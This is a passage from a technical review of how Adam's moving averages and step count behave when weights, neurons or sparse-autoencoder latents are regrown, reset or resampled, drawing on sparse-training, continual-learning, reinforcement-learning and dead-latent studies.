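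Xiao and colleagues call the gains from warm-up alone "limited", which understates their own results. At density 0.5, SMET improves on SET by 3.10 points, and own counts and warm-up account for 2.19 of those points, or 71%. The higher learning rate alone makes the result slightly worse. The share from own counts and warm-up falls to 67% at density 0.3, 58% at 0.2 and 42% at 0.1, but at all four densities they help more than the higher learning rate does alone.

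"Limited" is a fairer description when the comparison is with static training. SET with own counts and warm-up, but no increase in the learning rate, beats static training only at density 0.5. The static networks seem to have used the ordinary learning rate. Without a static run at the higher rate, we can't tell how much of SMET's lead over them comes from changing the connections and how much from the learning rate.

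At density 0.1, raising only the learning rate increases a regrown weight's first step late in training from 3.16α_0 to 10α_0, yet perplexity falls from 28.96 to 28.20. The overshoot is still harmful, since removing it lowers perplexity by a further 2.35 points. But the benefit of a higher learning rate for all the other weights can outweigh the harm from even a threefold increase in the overshoot.

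The table also doesn't separate the effect of giving regrown weights their own counts from the effect of the ten-step warm-up. The totals calculated earlier suggest that the counts account for most of the combined effect, since they remove far more of a steady weight's early movement than the warm-up does. Xiao and colleagues varied the warm-up length at density 0.2 and found that ten steps worked best.

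RigL's poor result is harder to explain. It beat SET by about two percentage points on ImageNet, but its perplexity here is about one point higher than SET's at every density. Overshoot could be part of the reason. Weights that RigL picks for their large gradients may have more consistent gradients than randomly chosen ones, and consistent gradients produce the highest peaks. But with SMET's changes in place, choosing by gradient is still 0.65 to 1.08 points worse than choosing at random, so most of the gap has some other cause.

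A separate count for every weight adds a third number to the two that Adam already stores. To save memory, SMET can group weights into blocks that share one count and one index. This is exact only if a whole block regrows together. If single weights regrew at different times within a block, restarting its count would slow the older weights, and leaving it alone would let the new ones overshoot. Xiao and colleagues tested the version that removes and regrows whole blocks, using a model with a billion parameters at density 0.1. Blocks of 32 weights raised perplexity by about one point compared with single weights. This increase comes from the coarser choice of connections, and possibly not from the shared count.

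### Restoring saved weights

A program can also restore old weights instead of initializing new ones. Yang switches off healthy neurons for long periods so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. When a neuron's random lifespan ends, the program saves its incoming weights and bias. After a random recovery period, the program restores them and gradually raises the neuron's output to full strength.

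Yang needs to save the weights of an inactive neuron because training continues to change them. The optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. What remains of m moves the weights for a few dozen steps after the neuron becomes inactive, and the shrinking continues for as long as it stays inactive. Restoring the saved copy undoes both changes.

The published algorithm doesn't save or restore m and v. In an ordinary implementation, both would keep decaying while the neuron is off. Yang's networks took about 350 steps per pass through the CIFAR10 training images, so ten passes would leave v at about 3% of its old value and m near zero. If the gradients came back at their old size and stayed steady, a restored weight's step would start at about 0.6α and peak at about 4α. The weights would return to their old values, but with a denominator too small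 for them. The gradual increase in the neuron's output limits the effect on the rest of the network but doesn't correct v.

Saving v with the weights would be a simple fix. Setting m to zero and keeping the shared step count would then give the same short, smooth start as a well-chosen copied v. Restoring the old m as well would push the weights in a direction the network may no longer need.

Yang compared restored weights with two common random initializations on three image classifiers and two datasets, with three runs each. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, accuracy was 94.2% with restored weights, 93.1% and 93.2% with the random initializations, and 93.4% with ordinary training. Restoring beat random initialization in 11 of the 12 comparisons. However, random initialization did not cause the severe instability that the paper describes as its motivation. Its final accuracy was at most two percentage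 points below ordinary training in 11 of the 12 cases, and nearly five points below in the other.

These comparisons change the weights but don't control Adam's state, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from each. Restoring a dead unit's last weights is also of little use, because those weights left it dead. A program would have to save a copy of the weights while the unit was still active, and the same training might then kill it again.

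### From single weights to whole units

Adam updates each weight separately, so the overshoot sizes for regrown weights also apply to the weights of replaced units. However, a regrown weight joins a unit that already responds to inputs and affects the output, while a replaced unit has only new weights.

A single weight can start at zero and still receive a gradient, because the rest of the unit supplies d·δ. But if all the weights of a ReLU unit start at zero, none of them ever receives a gradient. Setting only the outgoing weights to zero also prevents any immediate change in the output, but it delays learning in the incoming weights. Their gradient is proportional to the outgoing weights, so it is zero in the first step and very small at first after that.

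Adam works less well with a growing gradient than with a steady one. If the outgoing weights grow by about the same amount each step and nothing else changes, the gradient of the incoming weights also grows steadily. With a shared step count late in training, the incoming weights' step size then peaks at about 7.2α, close to the highest value Adam can produce at the default rates. If they have their own step count, starting at their first nonzero gradient, their step size stays within about 5% of α for the first dozen steps. This requires separate counts for the incoming and outgoing weights, because their first nonzero gradients arrive one step apart.

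A regrown weight's neighbours also provide better information about v than a replaced unit's do. The weight's gradient is the product of its input and its unit's backpropagated error, and other active weights share each of those factors. Multiplying the unit's average v by the input's average v, then dividing by the layer's average, gives a reasonable estimate, much like the one Adafactor uses for every weight. For a replaced unit, the old weights may be a poor guide to the size of the new unit's gradients, so only the information about the inputs remains useful. Xiao and colleagues didn't try this estimate, but it could make separate counts unnecessary in sparse training.

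A whole unit is easier to handle in one respect. Its incoming weights all start at the same time, so a single count is exact for all of them, as it is for SMET's blocks. For a sparse autoencoder latent with 512 encoder weights and 512 decoder weights, two or three counts add almost nothing to the roughly 2,000 numbers that Adam stores.

RigL's method of choosing connections does not work for the incoming weights of a dead unit. RigL can rank absent connections by gradient because the units at both ends work. A dead unit's incoming weights all have zero gradient on every input, so their new direction has to be chosen another way.

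The loss curve is also a much weaker warning sign when only a few units are new. In sparse training with a shared count, one fifth of the active weights overshoot at once, and the squared length of the update rises 39-fold. If a program replaces ten of 4,096 equally sized units in the same way, the squared length rises by only about 46%. If the new units have their own counts, it rises by about 4%, which leaves little for a further warm-up to remove. Even then, the ten units take steps three to six times too large and may lose their starting direction or die again, but the loss of the whole network might barely change. A researcher who sees no spike after replacing a few units therefore has to check the new units themselves to know whether the reset was correct.

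## Reset neurons in continual and reinforcement learning

Sparse training changes a network's connections while the task stays the same. In continual and reinforcement learning, the task changes too, so Adam's averages can become outdated even for weights that haven't been replaced. Some researchers therefore reset Adam's state but keep the weights. Others replace individual units, often without specifying what to do with Adam's state.

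### How changing targets make the averages stale

A continual learner trains on one task after another, and each switch can change the size and direction of every gradient. In reinforcement learning, this can happen within a single task. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Training pulls the estimate towards a target that comes partly from a frozen copy of the same network:

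```
target = r + γ·max_a' q_frozen(s', a')
loss   = (target − q(s, a))²
```

Here r is the immediate reward, s' is the next state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Every K updates, the program copies the current weights into the frozen network. This changes the targets and therefore the loss, but Adam's averages still contain gradients of the old loss. Those gradients fade from m within tens of updates but stay in v for thousands.

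Changing targets also seem to make units dormant. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR10 images, the number of dormant units fell with fixed labels and rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs. In reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, the number rose with the usual moving targets and fell with fixed random targets. The classifier used SGD with momentum, so units can become dormant without Adam's v. But v can still contribute, as Ellis and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lyle and colleagues in which lowering β2 stopped the share of dead units from growing.

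### Clearing everything when the target changes

In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) tested the simplest remedy, setting m, v and the step count to zero for every weight at each refresh of the frozen network. They ran Rainbow, a DQN with several later improvements, ten times on each of 12 randomly chosen Atari games. They tried seven values of K from 1 to 8,000, keeping the total number of updates the same.

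Resetting raised the median score at every K except 1, where it keeps Adam from building up any history. The best results came at values of K well below the usual 8,000. Asadi and colleagues then ran 55 games, and Rainbow with resets and K = 1,000 beat standard Rainbow with K = 8,000 on both mean and median score. The resets probably account for most of this gain, since K made almost no difference without them in the first 12 games.

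They attribute the benefit to removing "contamination" from old gradients. As evidence, they measured the cosine between m and the current gradient, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.389 just before a refresh and −0.002 just after.

The drop is weak evidence that the refresh changed anything. The paper's notation pairs each gradient with the m that already includes it. With β1 = 0.9, such an m has a cosine of 0.44 with the newest gradient even if all the gradients are unrelated noise. The near-zero cosine after the refresh suggests that the second measurement used the m from before Adam added the new gradient. If so, noise alone would produce about the same drop.

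Contamination seems to be only part of the explanation. When they reset Adam at random moments, on average once every K updates, scores still improved moderately, though less than with resets at each refresh, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on when the target changes. A full reset may also help by temporarily enlarging the updates. If gradients are mostly noise and ε is negligible, the first step after a reset is more than four times the usual size.

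Asadi and colleagues also cleared each average separately in the same 12 games. Clearing both worked best, clearing only v helped considerably, and clearing only m did little, which is consistent with m's much shorter memory.

It is still surprising that clearing only v worked so well, because Adam then divides an old, full-sized m by a new, very small √v. With noisy gradients and a step count that keeps running, the first step would typically be about 7.3α. The experiment's large ε may have prevented such a large step. At ε = 0.00015, which is 15,000 times Adam's default, the same step is only about 1.3α for a gradient of 0.001. Clearing only v could do much more damage with the default ε.

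Resets also helped with RMSProp, a variant of Adam that includes a warm-up, and an ordinary DQN. They helped only slightly in simulated robot control, where the target network shifts slightly after every update and there is no obvious moment to reset.

### Restarting only the step count

Ellis and colleagues argue that clearing m and v discards useful information. Their method, Adam-Rel, keeps both averages and restarts only the step count when the objective changes. They tested it with a DQN on ten Atari games, scoring random play as 0% and human play as 100%. Adam-Rel reached 65.7%, ordinary Adam 28.8%, and Adam with a full reset 23.5%.

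They also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience, makes 16 updates on it in these experiments, and then collects a new batch. Adam-Rel beat ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. At the 75th percentile of scores, Adam-Rel reached 338%, compared with 220% for Adam. Full resets did much worse than Adam-Rel on Atari, and much worse than ordinary Adam in Craftax, a survival game. With a full reset before each batch, m and v never cover more than 16 gradients.

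Adam-Rel was designed to prevent oversized steps after a sudden increase in the gradients. But in Craftax, Ellis and colleagues found that the gradients increased by only about 29% after each new batch with ordinary Adam. By their formula, a lasting increase of that size raises Adam's step to at most 1.27α. Setting β1 equal to β2 also prevents steps larger than α, yet it didn't improve on ordinary Adam in their tests. Preventing overshoot is therefore unlikely to be Adam-Rel's main benefit.

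Restarting the count while keeping v also shrinks the steps, to an average of 0.18 times their normal size over 16 updates if the gradients don't change. The higher learning rates that Ellis and colleagues chose for Adam-Rel largely make up for this. On Atari, they used 0.002 for Adam-Rel and 0.00025 for ordinary Adam, which makes Adam-Rel's average step about 1.4 times as large as ordinary Adam's. In Craftax, the rates were 0.001 and 0.0003, which makes it about 0.6 times as large. The main remaining difference is that Adam-Rel takes its largest step at the start of each batch and then takes steps about half that size. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may work like a learning-rate schedule.

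Full resets on Atari are also listed with a learning rate of 0.002, eight times the rate for ordinary Adam. A full reset doesn't shrink the steps, and with noisy gradients it makes them about 1.9 times as large as ordinary Adam's over 16 updates. The higher rate raises this to about 15 times. Such large steps may explain the poor results on Atari, but not those in Craftax, where full resets used the same rate as ordinary Adam.

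The DQN results conflict more directly with those of Asadi and colleagues, so Ellis and colleagues ran the same 12 games. A full reset again did worse than ordinary Adam. Their full-reset scores were close to those of Asadi and colleagues, but their ordinary Adam scored much higher than the earlier baseline. A weak baseline may therefore explain part of the benefit that Asadi and colleagues found, at least for the ordinary DQN. The experiments also differed in that Ellis and colleagues trained for a third as long, used different game settings, and changed the target every 250 updates. They did not repeat the test with Rainbow, which provided most of the evidence for full resets.

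The test of clearing only m could help resolve the disagreement, but Asadi and colleagues don't specify whether they restarted the step count in those runs. If they did, the treatment was almost the same as Adam-Rel, because old gradients fade from m so quickly, and it should have helped. If they didn't, the two results are compatible.

In both studies the weights stayed the same, so v still described them. After a unit is replaced, v describes weights that no longer exist, so the argument for keeping it is weaker.

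### Exchanging m and v between networks

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (October 2026) separates the effects of m and v more clearly. The researchers trained 308-parameter networks to compress two noisy signals into two numbers and then reconstruct both. Each pair of networks started from a common ancestor and learned to favour the same signal for different reasons. One network always received a clearer version of that signal, while the other was trained with a loss that gave 80% of the weight to that signal's reconstruction error. After 500 updates, the two networks reconstructed the signals about equally well.

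Both networks then received ten updates that favoured the other signal. The table shows how far each network's relative accuracy shifted towards that signal, averaged over 40 paired random seeds.

| Adam's state before the ten updates | Clearer-signal network | Weighted-loss network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own m and v | 0.362 | 0.165 | +0.197 |
| m exchanged | 0.362 | 0.164 | +0.198 |
| v exchanged | 0.195 | 0.322 | −0.127 |
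| Full reset | 0.157 | 0.147 | +0.010 |

Only swapping v changed which network adapted faster. A full reset nearly removed the difference by cutting the faster network's shift by more than half, and it didn't speed up either network. A reset can therefore slow learning when the existing v allows large, useful steps.

Most of the difference came from step size. On average, the first network's v gave its weights a step multiplier nearly twice as large as the second network's. In a follow-up with another 40 seeds, making all the networks' updates equal in length reduced the difference from 0.191 to 0.030.

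The pattern of v across individual weights also mattered. Exchanging the patterns still changed the difference by 0.079 when the average step multiplier for each unit in the first layer was matched. A v copied from live units can therefore have the right average for a new unit and still give some of its weights steps that are too large and others steps that are too small.

The effect was temporary, and after 500 updates on the new objective the two networks had almost the same relative accuracy. It also depended on β2. At β2 = 0.9, where v mostly reflects the last ten or so updates, a full reset widened the difference from 0.030 to 0.037 instead of removing it, and from 0.076 to 0.107 after a longer first phase of training.

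### Choosing which units to replace

Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues use, ranks units by how much they contribute to the next layer. It keeps a running average of the size of each unit's activation times the total size of its outgoing weights:

```
u_i ← ρ·u_i + (1 − ρ)·|h_i|·Σ_k |d_ik|
```

Here h_i is the unit's activation, d_ik is its outgoing weight to unit k, and ρ is a decay rate. The program replaces the unit with the lowest utility u_i in each layer at regular intervals, which are set by a replacement rate. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) interprets a rate of 10⁻⁴ as replacing one unit per layer every 10,000 training examples.

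The new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Its utility therefore starts at zero, which would make it the first candidate for replacement, so the program has to exempt new units for a set period.

ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, checks for dormant units every 1,000 steps in its Atari experiments and replaces all of them at once. It also uses random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Sokar and colleagues tested several alternatives:

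- Random outgoing weights gave lower scores, because they changed the network's output immediately.
- Scaling the incoming weights to match those of active units made little difference.
- Replacing random units, or the most active ones, caused performance to collapse.
- Choosing units by continual backpropagation's utility measure worked about as well as choosing them by activation.

ReDo helped most when a DQN made many updates per step of play, where ordinary training broke down. It did not improve simulated robot control with networks of the usual size. None of these tests varied Adam's state.

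Self-Normalized Resets, a method by Farias and Jozefiak, replaces a unit when it has been silent for unusually long given how often it normally fires. The method estimates the share p of examples on which the unit normally fires, and the chance of at least n silent examples in a row is then about (1 − p)^n. It replaces the unit when this chance falls to a threshold such as 1%. At that threshold, a unit that normally fires on 10% of examples is replaced after 44 silent examples, and one that fires on 0.1% is replaced after about 4,600.

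They derive this rule from a statistical test that balances false alarms against delay in detection. They also show that using a single waiting time for all units can produce far more errors when firing rates differ widely. However, with a threshold of 1%, the rule also replaces a healthy unit after up to one in a hundred of its ordinary silences.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, replace units that receive little gradient. They score each unit by dividing the average size of its gradient by the mean for its layer:

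```
G_i = E‖∂L/∂h_i‖ / ( (1/H)·Σ_k E‖∂L/∂h_k‖ )
```

To find dead ReLU units, a program has to measure this gradient below the ReLU, at z or the incoming weights, where it vanishes if the unit is dead. At the unit's output, the gradient is d·δ, which can be large even for a dead unit.

In simple networks, this score worked about as well as ReDo's, but their results differed in a newer design with layers that rescale activations and connections that skip layers. While training a simulated dog to walk, Liu and colleagues found that ReDo missed many units with weak gradients and replaced many with strong ones. ReDo did not restore learning in this design. Rescaling layers, skip connections and activation functions other than ReLU weaken the link between a unit's activation and its ability to learn.

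The published reset rules for Self-Normalized Resets and the gradient-based method, like ReDo's, change only the network's parameters. Following them literally leaves Adam's m, v and step count unchanged.

### Fresh averages in replaced units

In continual and reinforcement learning, units have often received gradients until shortly before they are replaced, so leaving Adam's state unchanged has different effects than in a sparse autoencoder whose latents have been dead for thousands of steps.

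Self-Normalized Resets shows how recent the optimizer's averages can be. The table assumes a threshold of 1% and batches of 16 examples, the size Farias and Jozefiak used in several tests.

| Share of examples on which the unit normally fires | Silent examples before replacement | Batches | m remaining | v remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 3 | 73% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 459 | 29 | 5% | 97% |
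| 0.1% | 4,603 | 288 | 0% | 75% |

Continual backpropagation can replace units whose Adam averages reflect even more recent gradients, because it always replaces the lowest-ranked unit, including when every unit in the layer is active. Resetting Adam's state therefore matters more for these units than for ones that died long ago.

The reset criterion also affects which error the old optimizer state causes. If a unit has low activation but strong gradients, as Liu and colleagues often found with ReDo, the old m and v have not decayed and can distort the new unit's first updates.

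A unit chosen for its weak gradients has the opposite problem. If its gradients have been a hundredth of the layer's average for several thousand updates, and its replacement receives average gradients, the old v is ten thousand times too small. Keeping Adam's state then makes the step size peak at about 6.6α, the same as clearing m and v but keeping the shared step count. For these units, giving the replacement its own step count matters more than whether the program keeps or clears m and v.

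A large ε can hide these errors in reinforcement learning. Sokar and colleagues used 0.00015, as did Asadi and colleagues. Clearing m and v under a shared count produces a peak of 6.57α, which this ε lowers to 5.8α for a steady gradient of 0.01, 3.0α for 0.001 and 0.6α for 0.0001. A reset that works well in an Atari program could therefore overshoot in a sparse autoencoder, where Gao and colleagues used an ε about 240,000 times smaller.

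### Results with SGD and with Adam

Farias and Jozefiak compared three of these methods with both SGD and Adam. SGD has no v or step count to mishandle, so a method that does much worse with Adam might have a problem with Adam's state. They used four series of changing tasks:

- Permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task.
- Random-label MNIST and random-label CIFAR10 give the same images new random labels.
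- Continual ImageNet asks the network to distinguish two new classes of photographs.

The table shows average accuracy on the last tenth of the tasks over five runs, with SGD before the slash and Adam after it.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR10 | Continual ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 71% / 64% | 11% / 11% | 18% / 15% | 78% / 58% |
| Continual backpropagation | 84% / 88% | 95% / 95% | 96% / 33% | 84% / 82% |
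| ReDo | 83% / 85% | 72% / 67% | 98% / 74% | 87% / 80% |
| Self-Normalized Resets | 85% / 89% | 97% / 98% | 99% / 98% | 89% / 85% |

Resetting neurons works worse with Adam than with SGD most clearly on random-label CIFAR10, where continual backpropagation drops from 96% with SGD to 33% with Adam, and ReDo drops from 98% to 74%. Continual backpropagation with Adam had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points between runs, so it probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

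But the pattern doesn't hold across the table. Self-Normalized Resets loses almost nothing on the same task, and all three methods do better with Adam on permuted MNIST. Adam may also be less suited to some tasks for reasons unrelated to resets, since the network without resets loses 20 points on Continual ImageNet. The comparison varies the optimizer and the choice of units but not the treatment of Adam's state. Testing the effect of that treatment would require each method to replace the same units with the same new weights, once with a full reset of Adam's state and once without.

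Replacing units too often can cancel the benefit of replacing them. With Adam on random-label MNIST, continual backpropagation reached 95% accuracy when it replaced one unit per layer every 1,000 examples. When it replaced one every 100 examples, or about every six updates, accuracy fell to 12%, roughly what the network achieved without resets.

Unit resets alone also did little for transformers in these experiments. Farias and Jozefiak trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text and changed the meaning of the tokens with each task. Over the last 50 of 500 tasks, the average loss was 3.01 without intervention and 3.02 with Self-Normalized Resets. It was 0.31 with a penalty on squared weights and 0.26 with both the penalty and resets. The attention layers have no units of this kind to reset, and their weights kept growing without the penalty.

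Resets helped more when the transformer was 16 times larger. With the penalty alone, an average of 33% of its units were inactive at any time, and the loss over the last 50 tasks was 0.41. Adding resets left almost no inactive units and lowered the loss to 0.33, but the four runs varied enough that the size of the gain is uncertain.

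## Resampling dead latents in sparse autoencoders

A dead latent in a sparse autoencoder has usually been inactive for so long that little of Adam's old state remains. But an oversized first step can still undo the reinitialization, since the new encoder vector is often deliberately small and its direction comes from the data.

### The 2023 recipe

Bricken and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 activation vectors and resampled four times, all in the first tenth of training:

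1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a chance of selection proportional to its squared loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these chances, scale it to length 1 and make it the new dictionary vector.
5. Scale the same input to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors and make it the new encoder vector. Set the encoder bias to zero.
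6. Reset Adam's parameters for every weight and bias that changed.

The window of 12,500 steps is half the interval between resamplings, so a new latent has 12,500 steps to settle before inactivity counts towards classing it as dead. Squaring the loss makes an input with three times the loss of another nine times as likely to be drawn, so the new latent starts out pointing at something the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The short encoder vector and zero bias are meant to make it fire only weakly, and only on similar inputs, so that it barely disturbs the rest of the network. It is unclear from the recipe whether the Adam reset includes the step count. After 12,500 steps without firing, m and v are close to zero anyway, so the count is the only part of the reset that could make much difference.

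The direction is only a rough guess, because the input also contains everything that live latents already reconstruct. If the missing part of an input is perpendicular to the reconstruction and has 10% of the input's squared length, the new dictionary vector starts about 72 degrees away from the missing part.

Two dead latents can also draw the same input. They then start with identical weights and cleared optimizer state and receive the same gradients, so they remain copies of each other. With 1,000 dead latents and equal chances for all 819,200 inputs, the expected number of such pairs is 0.6. If weighting by squared loss concentrates the draws on effectively a tenth as many inputs, the expected number is about 6. Drawing without replacement prevents these duplicates.

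Bricken and colleagues found that their method beat both no resampling and ordinary random reinitialization, though they published no rigorous ablations. Sudden loss spikes remained, and resampling too often made training diverge.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* supports seeding from badly reconstructed inputs. In autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, ordinary reinitialization did significantly worse than a version of the 2023 recipe, measured by how much of a language model's performance remains when reconstructions replace its activations. The post ranks resampling second in importance, after the number of latents, but its author stopped many runs early and describes the post as quickly written. None of these comparisons varied the treatment of Adam's state.

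### Why the loss jumps

Some of the spike can appear before Adam updates the new latents. With a zero bias, a latent fires whenever its encoder vector has a positive dot product with x − b_d, which happens about half the time for inputs unrelated to the latent's direction. A thousand new latents can therefore add hundreds of weak activations to every input. This is consistent with *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, which reports that the number of active latents rose sharply after each resampling, then quickly fell back to slightly above its old level.

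The size of the disturbance follows from a short calculation. Suppose D new latents point in unrelated directions, activations have n entries and a mean close to b_d, and each new encoder vector has length c. The squared length of the latents' combined output, relative to that of x − b_d, is then about:

```
c²·( D/(2n) + D²/(4n²) )
```

For n = 512, c = 0.2 and D = 1,000, this is 8%. Without the reduction to a fifth (c = 1), it would be 193%, so the new latents' output would be larger than the signal they are meant to help reconstruct. The reduction isn't enough when many latents change at once, since with 4,000 new latents the figure is 77% even at c = 0.2.

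A researcher can distinguish the immediate jump in loss caused by replacing latents from an optimizer problem by measuring the loss on one fixed batch just before the replacement, just after it, and after each of the next twenty steps. Adam can't have caused an increase that appears before its first step after the replacement. If the loss keeps rising over the next dozen steps, oversized updates are a more likely cause. Replacing fewer latents at a time reduces the immediate jump, and giving the new latents their own step counts reduces the overshoot.

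### Choices that interact with Adam

The same update turns a short encoder vector further than a long one. According to *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, Bricken and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows how far an encoder vector with 512 entries turns in its first 12 steps at that rate, late in training, assuming steady gradients and movement at right angles to the starting direction. In the re-warm-up, which is taken from the same post, the learning rate rises along a cosine curve from a tenth of its normal value over 1,000 steps.

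| Treatment after clearing m and v | Starting length 1 | Starting length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared count | 57° | 83° |
| Own count | 15° | 54° |
| Shared count, re-warm-up | 9° | 38° |
| Own count, re-warm-up | 2° | 8° |

A vector of length 0.2 can turn by more than 50 degrees in a dozen steps, even after a correct reset. The learning-rate re-warm-up is therefore useful even when the optimizer's step count is restarted. However, it also slows every live latent, which a lower learning rate for the new latents alone would avoid.

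Adam also makes the new latent grow quickly. If live encoder vectors have length 1 and the gradient keeps pushing up the latent's activation on the input that seeded it, that activation doubles in about 11 steps with a separate Adam step count for the latent and in 3 with a shared one. The latent's dictionary vector also takes full-sized steps from the start. Its gradient is proportional to the activation, which is weak at first, but Adam divides out that scale. Under plain SGD, the dictionary vector would barely move at first.

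Frequent resampling gives rare latents less time to learn, and with a shared step count, a new batch of latents can arrive while the previous one is still overshooting. Loss spikes can also affect the optimizer state of live latents. If a spike makes their gradients ten times larger for ten steps, v roughly doubles, and their steps are about 30% smaller once the spike ends. This effect takes over a thousand steps to fade. These problems don't prove why training diverged when Bricken and colleagues resampled too often, but a researcher who sees divergence should check the updates to live and new latents separately.

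The last interaction concerns the dictionary vectors, which training holds at length 1. At first, Bricken and colleagues simply rescaled the vectors after each step, which threw away any change in length that Adam had just made. They got a small but real reduction in loss by removing the useless part of the gradient beforehand:

```
g ← g − (g·d)·d
```

Here g is the gradient of dictionary vector d. Without this step, m and v also accumulate the part of g that would lengthen d, even though training prevents d from growing longer. The effect is probably strongest in a new latent, because its output starts out much too small and much of the gradient would therefore lengthen d. In the extreme case where all of it would, Adam moves every entry of d away from zero by the same amount. This turns d towards a vector with equal-sized entries, regardless of the data. For entries with a bell-shaped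 distribution and α = 0.001, the first update turns d by about 0.8 degrees if the latent has its own Adam step count and 2.3 degrees if it uses a shared one.

The program still has to rescale d after the update, because Adam's separate scaling of each entry can bring back some change in length.

### Ghost gradients

Resampling gives a dead latent new weights. The main alternative keeps the old weights and adds a loss term that gives the latent a gradient even though it isn't firing.

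In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, which apply to latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens. The program runs a second forward pass with only the dead latents and replaces their ReLU with an exponential:

```
e    = x − x̂
ê    = c·Σ exp(z_i)·d_i       (sum over dead latents)
loss = ordinary loss + s·‖e − ê‖²
```

The factor c makes ê half as long as the error e, and s makes the extra term as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both are constants in the gradient computation. Because exp(z) is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, even a latent with a very negative z receives a gradient. The dead latents' output is always shorter than the error it is meant to match, so this gradient tends to raise z until the latent fires.

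Anthropic reported that the method left very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling for the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the computation, but Anthropic argued that it was still worthwhile for very large autoencoders, in which more than half the latents could be dead despite resampling.

Later findings weakened the evidence for this advantage. In February, Anthropic disclosed on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had marked every latent as dead early in training. Google DeepMind then replicated the method and found that it performed worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra term by the fraction of latents that were dead made the method competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch to it.

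That fix is harder to explain under Adam. A dead latent gets its whole gradient from the extra term, so multiplying the term by a constant barely changes the latent's own steps, and the benefit must come from somewhere else. Without the fix, a single dead latent adds a term as large as the entire reconstruction loss. That term can affect the shared bias b_d and, unless the program holds e constant, live latents too. Anthropic's description doesn't mention holding e constant. The fix also shrinks a latent's v at the time it revives.

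### The auxiliary loss

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues is now more common. It also asks dead latents to reconstruct the error, but it keeps the ReLU and uses only the dead latents with the largest z on each input. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a version that selects up to 256 dead latents and gives the extra term a basic weight of 1/32:

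```
ê    = Σ ReLU(z_i)·d_i        (sum over the selected dead latents)
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)·‖e − ê‖²
```

This version holds e constant, so the extra term contributes no gradient to live latents. Its gradient does reach the shared bias, which can affect every latent's later z. At the recorded checkpoints, no run had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384.

In two papers, the loss greatly reduced the number of dead latents. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies autoencoders to medical search, the loss cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 when 64 were active at a time, and from 1,296 to 184 when 128 were active. The three runs in each setting varied a lot, but by far less than the drop. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports almost no dead latents with the loss and between 61% and 83% without it, at three layers of a model.

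*Size Doesn't Matter* also says that every major public recipe its authors know of, including that of Bricken and colleagues, includes such a loss or an equivalent. That claim is too broad unless resampling counts as an equivalent.

Simon and colleagues point out that the loss gives no gradient to a latent whose z is negative on every input, because the ReLU removes that latent from the extra term too. The loss helps latents whose z is positive but not among the top k. In their synthetic experiments, it mainly kept the z of those latents from falling below zero while the live latents shrank, and it didn't speed up their recovery. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, it reduced dead latents from about 75% to 25% and then stopped helping.

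Dead latents are also harder to revive in very sparse autoencoders. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that revival took much longer in these autoencoders and was never complete in some of them. *SynthSAEBench* found more dead latents when only 15 latents were active per input, despite the auxiliary loss, and suggests that those autoencoders had converged to poor solutions.

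### What m and v contain when a latent revives

Reviving a dead latent with an auxiliary loss leaves Adam in a different state from resampling it. A resampled latent has new weights, and if it was dead for a long time, its moving averages have decayed almost to zero. With an auxiliary loss, the latent keeps its old weights and has nonzero averages built from the gradients of that loss. When it starts to fire, the ordinary loss becomes the main source of its gradient, whose size can change suddenly.

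The weight of 1/32 doesn't slow a dead latent down, because Adam divides it out. But it does make v about a thousand times smaller than the same errors would produce at full weight. How much the average gradient changes at revival then depends on how often each loss reaches the latent:

```
r ≈ 32 · (share of inputs on which it fires)
       / (share of inputs on which the auxiliary loss selected it)
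```

This assumes large batches, consistent gradients and similar errors on both sets of inputs. The table applies the earlier formula for a sudden change in gradient size to a latent that the auxiliary loss had selected on 10% of inputs. The steps are for late in training and are given in multiples of α.

| Share of inputs on which the revived latent fires | r | Step 1 | Step 12 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
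|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 2.88 | 6.40 | 3.23 | 1.26 |
| 0.31% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.032 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A latent that revives on many inputs overshoots almost as much as one with zeroed averages and a shared step count. A latent that revives on a rare property instead nearly stops moving for thousands of steps, because its v still reflects the much more frequent auxiliary gradient. Rare properties are a large part of what wide autoencoders are supposed to find, so this slowdown may matter more than the overshoot.

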